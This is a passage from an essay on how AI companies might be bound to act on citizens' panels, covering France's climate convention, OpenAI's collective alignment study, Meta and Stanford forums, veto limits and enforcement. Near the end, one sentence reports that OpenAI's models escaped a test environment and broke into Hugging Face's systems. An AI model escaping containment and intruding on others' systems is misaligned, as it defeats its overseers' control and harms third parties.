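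| End domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours | A ban where a train takes less than two and a half hours, with exceptions |
| Tax new cars that weigh more than 1,400 kg | A tax on cars that weigh more than 1,800 kg |
| Make ecocide, or severe harm to the environment, a crime | A lesser offence with the same name |

People therefore disagreed about how many proposals France had carried out. In spring 2021 the news site Reporterre counted about a tenth as adopted unchanged, while ministers described most of them as in force or under way. Both counts could be honest, because a flight ban that covered far fewer flights than the members had proposed could count as in force but not as unchanged. At their last session, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of their proposals.

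Macron could not keep his promise without parliament, which may amend whatever it receives. He later dropped a planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution because the two houses could not agree on the wording. An AI company controls its own specification and training, so it cannot blame a parliament for changes to a panel's text. If it promises to adopt the text unchanged, it can usually do so.

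The three open refusals were arguably the best part of the French government's response. People who disagreed with Macron about dividends knew what he had decided and why. It was much harder to challenge ministers when they quietly weakened a proposal and still counted it as accepted.

### A reply that someone can check

A duty to respond would require the company to answer each of the panel's rules by a fixed date and to give a reason for every refusal. East Belgium's politicians must already give their citizens' assemblies such reasons. The company should be able to answer the persuasion panel within 60 days. It could mark each rule as adopted as written, adopted with changes, deferred to a stated date, or refused. A deferral without a date would count as a refusal.

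A company's reasons for not adopting a panel's rule have to be specific enough for someone to test. If the company answered the rule on savings with "We share the panel's concern and will continue to explore this area," a critic would have nothing to check. A better reply would be that the model mistakes 15% of honest plans for frauds, that the company will train it on the rule once an independent test puts the figure below 5%, and that it expects to reach that point by March. A journalist could then ask for the test result in March.

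The people who wrote a rule should also judge whether an edited version still says what they meant. If the company changed "may argue against a plan" to "may mention risks", it would probably list the rule as "adopted with changes", while most of the 71 members who voted for it would call that a refusal. The organisers could send the edited text to all 100 members and publish how many accept it. French participants formed an association to follow up on their proposals, and a small budget for a similar group would ensure that the company still had to answer to members after the panel closed.

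### What OpenAI did with 1,000 people's opinions

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which the company published reasons but went no further. It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts, not the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had selected the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the right answer. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking and scored ready-made criteria. They could also add their own criteria.

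OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. They matched most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker evidence for the Spec than it appears. If it counts pairs of answers, a model that chose at random would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. It might have agreed with the participants even where the Spec gave no guidance. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

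The company turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a model searched for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could pick up subtler points, such as inferring from one conversation that participants would want the model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. With either method, the participants ranked answers, and a model or a researcher inferred the rules they wanted.

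OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring some and rejecting others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

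There is a good reason to refuse tailored political content. One persuasive letter to one voter does little harm, but a model can write ten million of them. As OpenAI points out, the participants judged each conversation in isolation, so they had no particular reason to think about that scale. But OpenAI designed the study that way. It could have explained the danger and asked them again, and if they had changed their minds, it would not have needed to overrule them.

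The study also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, which it lists as a limitation. Asking would have been practical, since Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, brought back 685 of the same people for a later study. These participants and 297 newcomers ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts.

The later study examined the criteria that participants had written or scored in the first one. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues used these criteria to score answers and found that, when two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The dataset is public, so an outsider can see which answer people preferred and why. But the returning participants were again ranking answers and still had no vote on a change to the Spec.

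A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, which removes some of the disputes. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither criterion. A panel would have had to choose between them or record that it was split.

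OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it was investing in collective alignment, but the company still decides when to consult the public and what to ask.

### Forums that companies share

Meta's Community Forums come closer to a citizens' assembly because the participants talk to one another. A forum in October 2023 brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Democracy Technologies reports that the forum had two online sessions, one on how chatbots should give guidance and advice and one on how they should interact with people. The first topic is close to the persuasion panel's question.

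The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, designed and ran this forum with Meta as its sponsor and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab as a partner. The consultancy concluded that such forums are feasible and produce concrete recommendations. Researchers from the lab helped write up the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). These are the organisers' assessments of their own forum, though they may well be right that the discussions were good.

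In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum for six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* explains that academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them also answered participants' questions. The participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess.

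A company would be sensible to follow these findings. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) repeats them and calls public consultation an important step, but names no product or policy that Meta changed as a result. OpenAI's participants never discussed anything with each other, as Meta's did, but they got a clearer account of what happened to their views.

Sharing a forum also makes it easier for each company to do nothing. Six companies can praise the finding on user approval without any of them promising to apply it, so an agent could still spend someone's money without asking. The forum could fix this by requiring a separate reply from each company and printing the replies side by side, so that a missing one would stand out. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies, which makes separate replies more useful.

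### Legitimacy without power

Critics suspect that companies run these exercises to look democratic. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described participation without a transfer of power as "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". She classed consultation as tokenism when people have no assurance that anyone will act on their views.

Company funding may also skew which questions researchers study. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about sortition and deliberation have inspired AI companies to fund research on AI and democracy. Researchers can take that money and still do honest work. But a company would presumably rather pay for a study on how to consult people about its chatbot than one on whether it should be allowed to release the chatbot, so there may be too few studies of the second kind.

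Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to a few executives making such decisions. Austin quotes Sam Altman as arguing that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. That view is defensible, but Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to decide this for everyone. The article also cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation. A company could use a popular but powerless panel to argue that regulation is no longer necessary, and the panel would then make AI companies less accountable.

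A fair test of whether an exercise had any power is whether the company accepted something it didn't want. OpenAI's clarification about political content and the disability principle that Anthropic took from its 2023 exercise both seem to fail, because neither company had much reason to object. Passing once wouldn't prove much either. But if a company has consulted the public for several years and has never accepted anything that cost it money or inconvenienced it, Arnstein's term for the consultation probably applies.

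### When a company should be able to refuse

Companies have reasons to keep a veto. A panel might write a dangerous rule, such as one requiring the model to explain how it recognises a swindle. A rule might be illegal, such as one telling the model to remember that a user has stopped taking his medicine when privacy law requires his consent to keep that information. A rule might also be infeasible. OpenAI's reviewers asked, among other things, whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent, and a rule that depends on telling a fraud from an honest plan can work only as well as the model can tell them apart.

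None of these reasons requires the company to be the judge. A lawyer can check whether a rule is illegal, and an evaluator can check whether the model can follow it. The company could therefore have a veto limited to safety, law and feasibility. It would state which ground applied and publish its evidence, and an independent arbitrator would decide within 30 days. If the arbitrator upheld the veto, the panel would rewrite the rule. In an emergency the company could suspend a rule at once, but the suspension would end after two weeks unless the arbitrator extended it.

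A company would not have valid grounds to reject the panel's decision just because it thought the panel was wrong or expected customers to dislike the result. Companies will find this hard to accept, and some sincerely believe that they understand the risks better than 100 members of the public. They may be right about the risks, but whether a chatbot should let a competent adult gamble her savings on a restaurant is a question about values, and the company convened the panel because it had no special authority to answer it.

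Competition is a harder problem. If one company accepts binding rules on persuasion and its rivals don't, it may lose customers to chatbots that are better at selling. Landemore, writing with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares the race between AI companies to a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if confident that the others will too. Suppose a binding panel is worth 3 to a company if its rivals also accept one, because people come to trust chatbots, and −1 if it accepts one alone. Staying free is worth 1 whatever the others do. If *p* is the chance that the rivals accept, the company should accept when

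3*p* − (1 − *p*) > 1

which means that *p* has to be more than one half. A credible outsider who could confirm that the rivals were keeping their word might be enough to persuade it.

Landemore and Tang were writing about the pace of AI development, and persuasion may be different. A company whose chatbot is very good at keeping subscribers might do best if only its rivals had to follow the panel's rules. Staying free while the others accept would then be worth more than 3 to that company, and it would have to be compelled to join because no amount of trust would be enough.

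### Promises that somebody can enforce

| What binds the company | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A public pledge | Journalists, customers and sometimes a consumer regulator | The company can word it vaguely or withdraw it |
| A contract | Whoever has rights under it, in court | Going to court takes money and evidence |
| The company's charter | Directors and large shareholders | Users usually can't sue |
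| Procurement rules | Government buyers | They reach only companies that want the contracts |
| Law | A regulator or a court | It is slow to pass and stops at the border |

A pledge has some legal force if it is precise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a company that falsely claimed to have trained its model on a panel's text. A vague pledge such as "Our models are guided by what citizens told us" would be almost impossible to disprove. The persuasion panel should therefore ask for a pledge that names a document and a date.

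A contract would be stronger if the company signs it before the panel meets and someone else can enforce it. An independent trust could be the other party. English law also allows a contract to give rights to people who didn't sign it, so the 100 members could have a right to the reply they were promised. Judges might hesitate to supervise a model's training, but they could easily order a company to publish a late reply or to tell its users that it hasn't adopted the rules.

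A company's charter is less binding than it sounds. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires their directors to weigh a public purpose against profit. In general, however, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock can sue if directors fail to do this, so an ordinary member of the public can't.

OpenAI has also accepted outside conditions that go further. When it restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. On safety and security, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can also halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance.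 So a committee outside the normal chain of command can stop a release without putting the company out of business.

These conditions cover safety and security, so they wouldn't cover a citizens' rule on party politics. The campaign also doubts that the committee has what it needs. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and all of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Outsiders still don't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. A trust that enforced a panel's contract would have the same difficulty unless it had paid staff and a right to information.

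California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI responded by publishing a second, weaker framework for legal purposes. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators in the older framework, but says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" in the new one. The campaign is hardly neutral, but companies clearly have an incentive to promise less if the law punishes them for breaking promises they write themselves. A law on panels should therefore set the minimum requirements itself, including the deadline, the form of the reply and the permitted grounds for refusal.

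Governments could also give contracts only to companies that accept a panel's rules, which would reach the largest companies quickly. But an administration that can withhold contracts because of a model's values might pressure the panel that sets those values, especially on partisan issues. A general law is harder to abuse in this way. In the United States, a law that dictated what a model should say might be challenged under the First Amendment, so a duty to answer a panel would probably be easier to defend in court than a duty to obey one.

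### Who should convene the panel

Even a company bound by a contract can get its way by choosing the question. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that civil society should build the alternative to company rule, because only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful. It would exclude the AI industry from this role, and the universities that the industry increasingly funds. Stanford's lab had outsiders check its briefing materials, which is a real safeguard, but somebody else had already chosen the question those materials addressed.

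Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to facilitate a global deliberation, since their systems could put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in the same week. That reach is a reason to have the companies send out the question, but it doesn't follow that they should also write it or analyse the answers.

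Vandamme observes that assemblies run independently by civil society groups, without a public authority, usually have little effect on policy. Organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute support Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into international AI governance, but no AI company has to follow its assemblies' recommendations, even if the campaigners ask the right questions. Meta, by contrast, can put any question it likes to an assembly and act on the answer immediately.

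The persuasion panel would need an independent convener and a company that had already signed. A levy on several AI companies could fund the panel, paid five years in advance so that none of them could cut off the money after an unwelcome decision. The convener would set the question after public comment, hire the organisers and choose the experts. The company would deliver invitations through its app, supply evidence and answer questions as a witness. People who don't use the app would get invitations by post.

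The convener would also need oversight. Its board could include members whom parliaments and consumer groups can appoint and remove, and the convener should publish the questions it decided not to put to a panel. Otherwise it might spend its money on safe subjects and never ask panels about subscriptions.

The convener could also call people back for a later review. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that assemblies first set out values and later review whether institutions followed them. A year after the panel set the persuasion rules, the convener could give a review jury the company's written reply to the panel. If the company had never sent one, the jury would first ask the company's chief executive why.
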